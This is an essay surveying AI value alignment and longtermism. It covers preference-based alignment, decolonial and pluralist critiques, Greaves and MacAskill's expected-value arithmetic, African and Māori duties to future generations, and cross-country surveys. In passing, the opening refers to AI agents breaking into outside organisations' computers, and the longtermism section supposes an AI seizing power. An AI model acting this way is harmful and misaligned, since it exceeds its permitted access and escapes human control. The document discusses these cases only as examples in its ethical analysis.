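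This point about tolerance for error is the best part of Shah's case, and the incidents of 2026 fit it. When AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers, people could see that something had gone wrong without choosing between ethical traditions. Yet his answer leaves the villagers dependent on whoever sets the task. If the adviser works for the company and does exactly what the company meant, the villagers' protection has to come from the law. Shah acknowledges this by assigning the problem to governance. His division of labour works well only where governments protect people like the villagers.

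### From preferences to roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop the complaint into a proposal. They reject three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as much as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

They argue that people arrive at preferences by applying richer concepts such as honesty, beauty or kinship. They suggest modelling a decision as a process in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then chooses. "I prefer the forest" is only the result of this process. An adviser who knows the reason behind it can predict that the villager would also refuse a larger house, but might accept a mine that left the burial ground and the old trees alone.

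Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that expected utility theory is an incomplete account of rationality, because it covers how to pursue what we want but not what is worth wanting. They would still allow simple rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort.

For systems with a wider scope, they propose standards that fit the system's social role. A good general-purpose assistant, on their account, remains uncertain about what the user values and admits that some choices are hard. It helps people think without manipulating them, and it may refuse to help them harm others. In the land case, such an assistant would tell the official that it has no neutral way to convert kinship into money. It would explain what each side could lose in that side's own terms, and it would refuse a request from the company to hide the report on the river.

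Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already do something like this without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones the raters favour. The raters are usually judging whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than saying what they personally want, so their ratings are evidence about a standard.

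But roles can be bad or conflict with each other. A loyal adviser to a mining company and a fair adviser to a government would write different reports. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone affected should negotiate the standards. That is a reasonable way to keep the company from defining its adviser's role, but somebody still has to decide who is affected and what happens if those people can't agree.

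### What alignment papers assume about value

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common these assumptions are. They chose four influential papers on alignment and read 94 papers that cite them and deal substantially with value alignment. By their count, 79% of the papers didn't define or describe values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% based values on principles, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow.

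These figures apply less widely to alignment research than the sample suggests. All four starting papers concern training models on human feedback or preferences, and papers that cite them are likely to use similar methods. The sample could easily leave out researchers who study, for example, how to control a system that may be untrustworthy. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the 87% isn't surprising.

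Their count of papers that rely on preferences is more reliable than their claim that 53% treat values as static. Two people read each reviewed paper, and they agreed about 85% of the time on whether it used preferences or principles, but only 51% of the time on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The paper reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the percentages in its table average about 70%.

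Researchers sometimes leave values undefined on purpose. Smart and colleagues quote a 2023 paper that says openly that nobody has to solve the philosophy of human values before making a superhuman research system safe enough to avoid catastrophe. This is close to Shah's position. The paper gives a reason for leaving values undefined, and a critic needs to answer it.

By the four tests, using preferences as a stand-in for values is probably a cultural assumption in this part of the field. Researchers rely on it but seldom defend it, and neighboring traditions have good reasons to reject it. Replacing it would change what an adviser says about the forest, but would have much less effect on how to stop an agent from breaking into a computer. Consequentialism in effective altruism is a less clear case, because philosophers in the movement have argued for it at length.

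### The decolonial critique

Varshney (2024) argues in *Decolonial AI Alignment* that AI companies repeat a pattern from colonial rule, when Europeans treated their own morality as rational and universal and other people's as superstition. Scholars use "coloniality" for forms of domination like this that outlast empires. Varshney particularly criticizes moral absolutism, the belief that one set of moral rules is correct everywhere.

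Varshney argues that companies practise it when they sell access to a closed model whose values users can't properly change. They also practise it when they start from Western moral theories or accept values only as explicit instructions. The villagers might express what they owe the forest in a song or a dance, which an engineer can't add to a list of rules. Varshney says that even "harmless" doesn't specify who should be protected from harm.

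Varshney takes an alternative from Hindu thought, which distinguishes duties everyone shares, such as truthfulness and not harming living things, from duties that depend on a person's situation. A soldier may believe in non-violence and still fight, and a doctor may value truth and still lie to spare a patient a shock. Varshney proposes that communities train small, cheap sets of adjustments to an open model and share them in a public library. A controller would select which adjustments to apply in each context. In related work, Jacaranda Health has trained Meta's Llama 2 further on Swahili text for users in East Africa.

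This design may not settle the land dispute, because the villagers and the company both use the adviser and each could supply its own adjustments to the controller. The villagers might then read that the forest is a relative, while the company reads that it is an asset. For conflicts like this, Varshney points to existing research on combining preferences, which uses the methods that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise.

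Hindu tradition also has a history of domination, as Varshney acknowledges. Critics point to the oppression of Dalits, whom the caste order placed at the bottom, and of India's Adivasi, or tribal, peoples. Varshney retells the story of Ekalavya, an Adivasi youth who taught himself archery in front of a statue of a royal teacher. The teacher demanded his right thumb in return, and Ekalavya cut it off. Varshney reads the story as a warning that open technology is useless to communities that can't afford it. An Adivasi reader could also take it as a warning about Hindu tradition. Varshney cites defenders who think Hinduism can be separated from caste, but a forest community might reasonably want more than that assurance.

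Traditions outside the usual Western theories also disagree with one another. Care ethicists often allow a parent to favour their own child, but Varshney describes a Hindu ideal under which such favouritism is selfish.

It is also easy to include a tradition in name only. In *Stimuli from selected non-Western approaches to AI ethics*, a short paper, the independent researcher Ziesche (2023) compares ten concepts with Western guidelines and judges seven fully compatible. One is *mauri*, a Māori idea of life force, which Ziesche counts as compatible because it raises awareness of existential risk. But saying that a forest is alive is not a warning about human extinction. The two ideas look compatible mainly because the translation leaves out what is distinctive about *mauri*.

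### Limits, and rules for conflict

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to a single one. It differs from relativism, the view that a moral claim can be right only relative to a culture or a person. A pluralist can think kinship and prosperity are both real goods and still say that slavery is wrong everywhere. So pluralists need to say which values they exclude and what to do when the values they accept conflict.

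Varshney mostly avoids the first question. He answers the objection that a model might end up with no notion of right and wrong by saying that dismantling such paternalistic arguments is part of decolonisation. That reply gives a developer no guidance when a community asks for help punishing people who leave its religion. His own distinction suggests a better answer, since the duties common to everyone could set a minimum that no local adjustment may remove.

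Human rights are the obvious candidate for such a minimum, though Varshney criticises Anthropic for drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the declaration's favour, the Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang and the Indian reformer Hansa Mehta helped to draft it. But in 1948 much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote on it. Their exclusion is a good reason to reopen parts of the text, but a much weaker reason to let a model help with torture.

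In *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that much work on "pluralistic" alignment has little theory behind it. Developers have to decide what counts as a value, whose values to collect, and how to measure and combine them. They also need to explain why each choice is legitimate, but often don't. Kasirzadeh warns that this may lead to "pluralistic washings", in which a company gathers many opinions and then combines them by a rule it never defends.

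The rule matters a great deal. With the same 2,000 townspeople and 400 villagers:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Add up gains and losses | The mine wins, 20,000 to 16,000 |
| Hold a vote in which everyone backs their own interest | The mine wins, 2,000 to 400 |
| Avoid the largest loss to any one person | The forest stays, because a villager would lose 40 and a townsperson 10 |
| Require the villagers' consent | The villagers decide |

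Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give some grounds for choosing among such rules. In their copyright example, most users might enjoy a model that copies stories freely, yet authors could hold a veto because respecting people includes respecting what belongs to them. They connect this with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which tests principles by whether anyone could reasonably reject them. The villagers could reasonably reject a principle that lets outsiders buy a relative against their will. But townspeople without work could ask why 400 people should control copper that would benefit thousands. A veto also always favours whoever already holds the land.

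India's Supreme Court faced a dispute much like this one in 2013. The mining company Vedanta wanted bauxite from the Niyamgiri hills in Odisha, which the Dongria Kondh, an Adivasi people, revere as the home of their god. The judges told village assemblies to decide whether the mine would violate the community's religious and other rights, rather than trying to price the hills. The state government chose 12 villages to hold the assemblies, and all 12 rejected the mine. Campaigners had objected that more than 100 villages had a stake in the hills and should have been asked.

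## Equal weight for people who do not yet exist

The village assemblies at Niyamgiri could not consult the people who will live in those hills in 2200. William MacAskill thinks governments and donors leave such people out far too often. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, he bases longtermism on three premises:

1. Future people matter.
2. There could be very many of them.
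3. We can affect how well their lives go.

To show that future people matter, MacAskill imagines dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail. If a child is going to cut herself on the pieces, he has the same reason to clear them up whether she comes by next week or in a hundred years. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and the population stays at its present size, some 80 trillion people are still to come. Anyone who worries about where to bury nuclear waste already thinks that we can affect future people.

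In his review of *What We Owe The Future*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist finds nothing revolutionary in these three premises. Sweden's constitution already directs public institutions to promote a good environment for present and future generations. A reader could accept all three premises and conclude only that her government should cut emissions faster.

### What strong longtermism adds

The philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, defend something far more demanding. They argue that effects on the far future, meaning everything more than about a century away, are the most important feature of what we do today. In our biggest decisions, such as how to spend a charitable budget or which career to choose, they think any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does most of its good there. Their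 argument uses premises that go beyond MacAskill's three:

- Summing welfare. The value of an outcome is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives in it, including people who will exist only if we choose that outcome.
- No discount for distance in time. A given amount of welfare counts the same in the year 3000 as it does today.
- Acting on small probabilities. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit counts in proportion to the size of the benefit.

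Greaves and MacAskill think a version of their argument works without summing, but they call the zero discount "near-essential". A discount of 1% a year would make one life today count as much as about 21,000 lives a thousand years from now. Economists discount future money partly because later generations will probably be richer. The discount at issue here applies merely because a benefit comes later, and almost all moral philosophers reject it. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed that this discount should be zero.

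Small probabilities cause more trouble. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The long shot has an expected value of a million lives, yet a donor who takes it will almost certainly save no one. Greaves and MacAskill think this is one of the most likely ways their argument could fail. They defend the argument partly with a series of gambles devised by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, each with a very slightly lower chance of success than the one before and a far larger prize. A donor who prefers the certain rescue to the final long shot must at some point turn down a far larger prize because it is very slightly less likely, which also looks irrational.

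They also deny that the probabilities are so tiny. They estimate that $1 billion of careful spending on AI safety would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, and cyclists wear helmets against smaller risks. This answer works better for governments than for individuals, since at that rate a $10,000 donation would lower the risk by one in 10 billion.

### What 10²⁴ does in a calculation

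Greaves and MacAskill say that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future beings is at least 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. They include conscious machines, if there are any. The number comes from scenarios like these:

| Scenario | Centuries | Lives per century | Total lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
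| The same, with conscious digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Humans settle the solar system | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Humans settle the Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |

On these figures, a one-in-1,000 chance of filling the solar system adds 10²⁴ future lives to the expected number, while certainty that humanity stays on Earth would add at most 10¹⁸. So the estimate depends almost entirely on settling space. Greaves and MacAskill reply that nobody should be nearly certain this won't happen, since there is no known scientific obstacle to it.

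They also run their calculations with expected future populations of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives 10¹⁴ differently, from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for a billion years on Earth. Hayden Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, cites David Thorstad's arguments that a long habitable future for the planet doesn't show that we should expect very many people, though Wilkinson finds Richard Chappell's reply persuasive.

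The calculation for AI safety goes as follows:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe this century at least as bad as extinction is 0.1%.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. That lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000.
3. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, the expected gain is 10¹⁹ lives.
4. A billion dollars contains 10 million lots of $100, so each $100 is worth 10¹² lives, or a trillion.

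Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at about $4,000, so $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives. If the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, $100 spent on AI safety still saves 100 lives, 4,000 times as many as the nets.

Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard evidence for the 0.1% or the 1%. They consider a reader who puts both figures at 0.001% and expects 10¹⁴ future lives. For this reader, $100 buys only 0.001 lives, and nets are the better choice. But if she keeps both percentages and accepts 10²⁴ future lives, the same $100 buys 10 million lives. Nets would then be the better choice only if $1 billion lowered the risk by less than about one in four billion billion. With 10²⁴ in the calculation, hardly any evidence about AI or the quality of the research can make nets the better choice. Such evidence can still help a longtermist choose between AI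 safety and pandemic prevention, because the same number multiplies both.

Discounting future lives has the opposite effect. If 10¹⁴ people live over the next million years, about 100 million are born each year. At a discount of 1% a year, together they count as much as 10 billion lives today. The $100 spent on AI safety then saves the equivalent of 0.01 lives today, less than if it were spent on nets.

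The estimates date from 2021, when far fewer people worked on AI safety. Greaves and MacAskill say their argument depends on how neglected these problems are, and they aren't sure it would still call for big changes if a tenth of the world's income already went to solving them. Greaves and Tarsney likewise say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism.

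### Better lives or more lives

"Helping future people" can mean improving the lives of people who will exist anyway or making it possible for more people to exist. Suppose 1,000 people will live on an island next century, each with a welfare of 50. The government can afford one project. A clinic would raise each islander's welfare to 60. Draining a marsh would make room for 500 more people, each with a welfare of 50, without affecting the original 1,000.

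On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. The clinic would raise the total from 50,000 to 60,000 and draining the marsh would raise it to 75,000, so the government should drain the marsh. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The clinic would benefit 1,000 people, but draining the marsh would benefit nobody, because the extra 500 people would have had no level of welfare, good or bad, if they had never existed.

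Bykvist thinks MacAskill's real departure from common sense is his view that it is a loss when a happy person never comes to exist. We can care about everyone who is going to live without accepting that view. MacAskill tentatively argues for summing welfare, but he has only one chapter for the subject. Bykvist notes that MacAskill failed to convince many reviewers who weren't already drawn to utilitarian thinking, including professional philosophers.

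Bramble (2023), in *The Heart of the Problem with Longtermism*, argues that longtermists mainly want more people to exist, even if they say they want to help future people. If an asteroid were going to destroy the Earth in 200 years, there would be no later people to help unless somebody stopped it. Longtermists would try to deflect the asteroid so that trillions of people could live, rather than conclude that they could stop worrying about the distant future.

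Longtermists' best evidence that future lives matter comes from thought experiments about extinction. Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Larry Temkin imagined a pill that gives everyone alive 120 wonderful years instead of 80, but leaves humanity with no descendants. Taking it seems terrible, although everyone who takes it is better off. Longtermists infer that the loss lies in the happy lives that never happen.

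Bramble answers with two cases. In one, a far-future society has achieved everything it wanted in art and science, and its members unanimously decide to have no children. In the other, you own a wand that would create trillions of happy beings in a part of the universe nobody can ever reach, and you choose not to use it. Neither choice seems bad to him, though each prevents trillions of happy lives. He suggests that ordinary extinction seems worse to us because it is so sad, and that we mistake the sadness for a further harm.

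A defender can say that these cases show only that nobody has a duty to create people. MacAskill accepts that there is no such duty and still thinks a world with more happy people is better. Everyone in this dispute relies on intuitions about imaginary cases, so agreement within a small group of similarly educated philosophers is weak evidence.

Person-affecting views have a serious problem too. Building the clinic would change when couples on the island meet and have children, so different people would be born. On a narrow version of the view, nobody can compare the island with the clinic to the island without it, because the islanders would be different people. Greaves and MacAskill point out that similar reasoning would undermine the case for acting on climate change, since climate policy also changes who is born. A wide version avoids this by comparing the two populations person by person,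 even though they contain different people.

They use the wide version to argue that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on the total view. An AI that seized power might fill the galaxy with beings of its own. If a huge population will exist whatever we do, then improving its members' lives is a benefit on almost any view. This is a good reply for futures full of beings who can feel. But if the AI killed everyone and filled the galaxy with machines that felt nothing, nobody would be there to benefit, and the case would again depend on whether we count the loss of people who never lived.

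### Ancestors and shared land

Many African philosophers explain duties to future people through what the living owe the dead. *Intergenerational Justice and the Environment in Africa* (2024) describes a community of the living, those yet to be born and dead ancestors who are still present. They share the land one after another. The living owe gratitude to their forebears for leaving the land usable, and they show it by looking after the land for those who come next. The Oromo of Ethiopia also extend justice and respect to other species and to the earth.

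In 2012 the philosopher Kevin Behrens turned such beliefs into an argument that doesn't require anyone to believe in the presence of ancestors:

1. The environment belongs to a community that includes past and future generations.
2. Earlier generations preserved it for us, so we owe them gratitude.
3. This gratitude would be hollow unless we treated later generations as kindly as earlier ones treated us.
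4. We therefore owe later generations an environment that can meet their basic needs.

Behrens's argument avoids the problem of changing identities because the debt is to people who have already lived, so he doesn't have to know who will be born. His argument is weaker for people whose predecessors ruined the land, since they have less to be grateful for. Those people would have to rely on the claim that the environment was never theirs alone.

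The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu thought the most pressing duty to the ancestors was to look after the land. *Moral Duties Towards Future Generations* (Nyamudo, 2026) quotes him as saying that a traditional African would be baffled to hear Western philosophers debate whether the unborn have rights. In *Thoughts on our Obligations to Future Generations*, the Cameroonian philosopher Ernest-Marie Mbonda writes that the chain of generations never ends and that each generation has to avoid being the weak link. He feels as obligated to grandchildren he may never see as to those already born, though his immediate duties are mostly to the people nearest him.

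These philosophers don't represent all African thought. In 1969 the Kenyan scholar John Mbiti claimed that traditional African ideas of time contain almost no future, because they don't treat events as part of time until they happen. Kwame Gyekye and others disputed this claim, which is also hard to reconcile with Mbonda's endless chain.

Nyamudo draws on Ubuntu to give two reasons why people who are not yet born have dignity. They belong to the community, since its members will bring them into being, and they already influence what living people do, as when expectant parents set aside food and clothes. One objection is that Ubuntu ties being a person to how one treats others, and the unborn can't treat anyone well or badly. He replies that potential relationships count too.

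Nyamudo also considers a conflict between generations, in which a state has saved gold for future generations and a storm then destroys many citizens' houses. He thinks the state should spend the gold on the citizens, because they are in danger now, while the threat to future people is only probable. The state can save more gold later, and there will be no future people unless living people survive to have them.

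A longtermist could agree with most of this. But suppose the gold is the only way to pay for stopping an asteroid that will hit in 200 years. The state couldn't make up for spending it by saving more later, so much of Nyamudo's argument for spending the gold on houses would no longer apply. Nyamudo also condemns a man in a thought experiment by the philosopher Clark Wolf. The man lives comfortably on an island by using up its only resource, so none of the people who arrive after him can survive. They will arrive whatever he does, so he is making people worse off rather than preventing them from existing.

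Nyamudo seems to attach no value to the sheer number of future people. He argues that South Africa's government should not discourage poor people from having children, but his reasons are the parents' dignity and freedom. He does not appeal to the happy lives their children might lead, which would be an obvious further argument if he were adding up welfare.

### Guardianship

Māori philosophers describe a similar duty with the terms *whakapapa* and *kaitiakitanga*. *Whakapapa*, which means placing in layers, connects people with their ancestors, their descendants and the rest of nature. According to the Blog of the APA's *Kaitiakitanga and Climate Change* (2022), understanding these relationships can help people see their responsibilities within them. *Kaitiakitanga*, usually translated as guardianship, is one name for such responsibilities. The Māori philosopher Krushil Watene (2022), in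 *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*, treats it as a way to protect relationships between people and their environment. Watene mentions greetings in which Indigenous people introduce themselves by naming their rivers, mountains and ancestors.

New Zealand wrote something like this into law in 2017, when it made the Whanganui River a legal person with two guardians who speak for it, one nominated by Māori tribes and one by the Crown. The guardians protect the river's health and its ties with the people who live along it, and they don't have to estimate how many people it will ever benefit.

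Guardians can consider distant descendants. New Zealand Geographic's *Uncle Tangaroa and the mokopuna* explains that Māori consider how a decision will affect the grandchildren's grandchildren, who stand for all later descendants. MacAskill quotes Oren Lyons, a faithkeeper of the Onondaga and Seneca nations in North America, who asks whether each decision will benefit the seventh generation. This is good evidence that concern for the future is common sense in many traditions, as MacAskill argues. But seven generations cover roughly two centuries, whereas 10²⁴ lives would require settling other planets. A council can also answer Lyons's question without knowing how many people the seventh generation will contain.

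### Living members against possible people

A health minister might have to choose between saving 1,000 patients and funding a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating a quintillion extra happy people. By expected value, the project is a thousand times better.

None of these relational accounts would support her choice of the project. Behrens holds that later generations can claim only what meets their basic needs, and people who never exist have no needs. Mbonda asks the living to keep the chain of generations unbroken, which doesn't require them to make each generation as large as possible. A guardian who let the patients die would neglect relationships that guardianship is supposed to protect.

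They would still give her a strong reason to prevent extinction. A generation that let humanity die out would break Mbonda's chain and fail everyone who had kept it going. This reason doesn't become a thousand times stronger if humanity could have settled a thousand times as many planets. But it gives her no way to calculate how much of the health budget a 1% risk of extinction would justify, so she would have to use her judgement.

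Longtermists set limits as well. MacAskill says that we may favour people close to us and should not violate rights for a greater good. Greaves and MacAskill claim a duty to do nearly the best thing for the far future only when the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint forbids it and the personal sacrifice is fairly minor. They think these conditions hold for most choices about where to give money. So longtermists would object if the minister harmed the patients, but might accept her declining to save them.

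Bykvist doubts that MacAskill's limits will hold. When two moral principles conflict and we don't know which is right, MacAskill recommends the option with the highest expected "choiceworthiness" across both. A principle that puts the stakes at a quintillion lives will nearly always outweigh one that puts them at 1,000.

### Which premises are cultural

By the four tests, concern for future people isn't a cultural assumption. Longtermists argue for it, and so do philosophers in Cameroon and New Zealand who have little else in common with them. Equal weight across time is also a poor candidate for one. Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit all defended it in print, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state it as a moral premise in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. Mbonda comes close to the same view from a very different starting point.

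Summing welfare across possible people is a better candidate for an unargued assumption. Longtermists do this whenever they multiply a small reduction in risk by 10²⁴ future lives. Philosophers have debated the practice for decades, but a newcomer may accept it without argument. Someone who is persuaded by the glass bottle example and then meets that figure may not notice that the example isn't about creating more people. Person-affecting philosophers and the relational traditions have given reasons for rejecting this kind of summing.

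Longtermists argue least for their assumption that our duties to future people don't depend on any relationship with them. MacAskill compares future people to the inhabitants of a newly discovered Atlantis, whom we should consider even though we have no ties to them. He also grants that we may give extra weight to people who are close to us or have helped us. But this treats a relationship as a multiplier on how much someone's welfare counts. If future people had only a thousandth of the weight of people alive today, 10²⁴ would shrink to 10²¹ and the recommendation would stay the same. Behrens and Wiredu think the relationship creates the duty and helps determine what it requires, which no multiplier can represent. Mbonda would not see his descendants as like the Atlanteans, because the Atlanteans are strangers.

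Western thinkers have also based duties to the future on ties with the past. In 1790 Edmund Burke called society a partnership between the living, the dead and those yet to be born. More recently, *What We Owe the Past*, a critique of MacAskill, draws on the German philosophers Walter Benjamin and Theodor Adorno to argue that what we owe the future depends on what we owe the past. Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's national academy, therefore seems to overstate the novelty of Watene's project of including ancestors in a theory of duties to future generations when it calls the project unprecedented in contemporary Western philosophy. The detached view is the custom of one philosophical tradition within the West.

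Replacing these premises changes some conclusions much more than others. With 10²⁴ future lives, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids is worth 300,000 lives, but with 10¹⁴ it is worth 0.00003, far less than the same money spent on bed nets. The case for AI safety depends less on these premises. If a catastrophe would kill the 8 billion people alive today and we count only them, Greaves and MacAskill's estimates give 0.008 lives per $100, about a third of what bed nets achieve. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% instead of 0.1%, the figure rises to 0.08, and AI safety does more good than bed nets even without counting future people.

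Longtermists have a strong reply to the charge that their outlook is parochial. They say equal weight cures parochialism, because people have always used relationships as an excuse to ignore outsiders. Peter Singer described moral progress as an expanding circle, growing from family and tribe to the nation and beyond. Toby Ord, whom Bramble quotes, calls equal concern across time "a crucial next step". Someone whose duties come from shared land or ancestry may owe little to a refugee's descendants. Nyamudo avoids this problem by treating all humanity as one community, but a tie that everyone shares comes close to the impartiality longtermists want.

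This is a good defence of equal weight, but it doesn't support summing. Earlier reformers extended moral concern to people who already existed, and abolition made enslaved people better off. But if the government builds the clinic, the 500 people who might have lived on the drained marsh will never exist, and nobody will have treated them unfairly.

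## What surveys across countries show about future generations

In surveys that compare countries directly, people in Western countries mostly express less concern for distant future people than people elsewhere do, the opposite of what we would expect if such concern were peculiarly Western. But the answers change a great deal depending on how far into the future a question is set and whether concern would require a sacrifice, so agreement with a general principle is weak evidence of support for longtermism.

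### Agreement with general principles

*Two Faces of Intergenerational Justice* (Hiromitsu, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of 3,619 people in seven countries, about 500 in each, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents rated twelve principles about what people living today owe to "those who will live in the future". The scale ran from 0 ("highly inappropriate") to 6 ("very appropriate"), with 3 for "cannot decide" and 5 for "appropriate".

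The table gives the average for all twelve principles and for three of them separately. The "survival" principle is that we need to ensure that humanity and civilisation don't end because of our actions. The "inheritance" principle is that our ancestors left us a civilisation, which we should develop and pass on. The "total well-being" principle is that we need to maximise the sum of our own well-being and that of future people.

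| Country | All twelve | Survival | Inheritance | Total well-being | Respondents with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.77 | 4.91 | 4.82 | 4.65 | 33% |
| France | 4.79 | 5.01 | 4.86 | 4.66 | 27% |
| Japan | 4.35 | 4.60 | 4.54 | 4.19 | 47% |
| China | 4.99 | 5.21 | 5.16 | 4.86 | 85% |
| India | 5.19 | 5.13 | 5.29 | 5.17 | 83% |
| United Arab Emirates | 5.28 | 5.25 | 5.34 | 5.17 | 80% |
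| South Africa | 5.24 | 5.27 | 5.25 | 5.07 | 50% |

Only Japan scored lower than the two Western countries. After Hiromitsu and colleagues adjusted for age, education, city living and other differences between the samples, India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa still scored clearly higher than the United States, but China's lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

Respondents tended to approve of all the principles, including ones that can conflict. A government can't always maximise total well-being and also keep every generation equally well off, yet both principles averaged above 4.7. How the principles ranked is therefore more informative than their scores. In all seven countries, inheritance scored 0.12 to 0.35 points higher than total well-being. African philosophers such as Kevin Behrens and Ernest-Marie Mbonda also base duties to the future on what earlier generations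 left us. Americans and the French seem to find that reason at least as natural as adding up welfare, so the detached view of future people may be unusual in the West too.

The survey can't show whether people accept summing welfare across possible people. Someone who wants to maximise total well-being may be thinking of better lives for people who will exist anyway. Respondents did not have to choose between improving those lives and creating additional happy people.

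Hiromitsu and colleagues also divide the principles into two themes. "Survival justice" covers avoiding harm and preserving nature and civilisation, and "distributive justice" covers how generations share benefits and burdens. Support for survival justice varied less between countries. The division is tentative because a factor analysis of the whole sample found no stable grouping, and the map they used to support it compares only seven countries.

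Questions about law produced similar agreement. *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025) reports a survey of 2,938 laypeople in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They widely endorsed three ideas:

- The law should protect future humans more than it does now.
- At least some people who will live in the near and far future should have legal personhood and standing, which would let someone bring a case on their behalf.
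- In some national and international law-making scenarios, future people's interests should take priority over those of present people.

The third result is the most striking because present people lose something in those scenarios. But it holds in only some scenarios, so it falls well short of strong longtermism. The countries are also less varied than their number suggests, since half are Western and none is poor by world standards.

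### How many generations ahead

Hardly any of the twelve principles include a time frame, so a respondent who agrees that we should avoid harming future people may be thinking only of her grandchildren.

In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues asked 603 Americans how many generations ahead people should think when they make decisions together. They recruited the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and told them that a generation covers 25 years. Another 593 people answered a similar question about government legislation.

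The team also gave participants the Impartial Intergenerational Beneficence Inventory, a questionnaire based on longtermist ideas. It has seven statements about helping future people, and respondents rate each one for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million years from now. About a fifth of participants counted as impartial, meaning their concern was high and didn't decline for people further in the future.

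The other participants named about nine generations on average for collective decisions and eight for legislation, or 200 to 225 years. A few very large answers pulled up the average, so most of them probably named fewer. The impartial group named an average of 19 generations for collective decisions and 14 for legislation, both less than 500 years. So even people who say they care equally about someone a million years away choose a much closer horizon when they have to name one.

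In another experiment, Americans placed each of the next 50 generations inside or outside a set of circles of moral concern, scored from 3 for the innermost circle to 0 for outside them all. Among people who weren't impartial, the average first fell below 1, the score for the "fringes", at the eighth generation, which scored 0.92. Law and colleagues connect this with the seventh-generation principle of the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy that includes Oren Lyons's Onondaga and Seneca nations. The match is probably a coincidence, because concern declined gradually and a slightly different cut-off would have picked out a different generation.

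Nine generations would contain about 22 billion people if 100 million are born each year. That is roughly 0.03% of the 80 trillion in MacAskill's estimate, so this horizon leaves out nearly everyone the longtermist argument depends on. But nine generations may be enough to affect a donor's decision. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, counting the next nine generations as well as people alive today raises the value of $100 spent on AI safety from 0.008 lives to about 0.03, slightly more than $100 saves through bed nets. A donor who reasons this way must count people who would never be born as lives lost, and the participants didn't say whether they would count them that way.

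### When concern has a price

*Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion* (Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) reports a related experiment that compared what people agree with and what they prioritize. About 5,600 people took part: 1,363 in the United Kingdom, 1,373 in Australia, 1,320 in South Africa, 1,028 in the Philippines and 521 in Argentina. They first filled in the same inventory, which told them to assume that humanity would survive to each date. The control group, which read nothing beforehand, averaged about 70 out of 100.

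Participants then divided 100 "moral concern points" among twelve recipients, including family members, friends, strangers, people in need, animals and plants. Two of the twelve were future generations, one within the next century and one beyond it. The control group gave these two about 10 points in total, while an equal split among all twelve would have given them almost 17.

When Law and colleagues used the same task in the United States, the control group gave 66 points to family, friends and acquaintances, 15 to animals and plants, and 11 to strangers and people in need, which left at most 9 for future generations. Participants therefore treated future people much as they treated living strangers. Most of the shortfall came from favouring their own circle, so it doesn't show that people care especially little about the future. Longtermists often compare distance in time with distance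 in space, and this result suggests that many people do too, though they favour those closest to them in both cases.

The experiment also tested whether an argument could change people's priorities. The other half of the participants read a version of MacAskill's story about broken glass on a trail, with the message that "harm is harm, whenever it occurs", and three longtermist principles. They were also asked to write about what they could do for later generations. Their inventory scores were 6 points higher than the control group's, though some of this rise may reflect politeness towards the researchers, who had just presented the longtermist view. They gave future generations only 1 more point out of 100 than the control group did, a difference that was statistically significant in three of the five countries. They gave about 2 fewer points to family, friends and acquaintances.

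Hiromitsu and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked about policies instead of principles. They asked respondents to imagine that the government wanted to raise taxes to fight climate change, and to tick every argument they would find persuasive. Only 37% ticked the most popular argument, that we should keep nature and society clean for future people, though it had averaged 5.21 out of 6 as a principle. When the policy was a ban on a technology that would benefit us but harm future people, 36% ticked the most popular argument.

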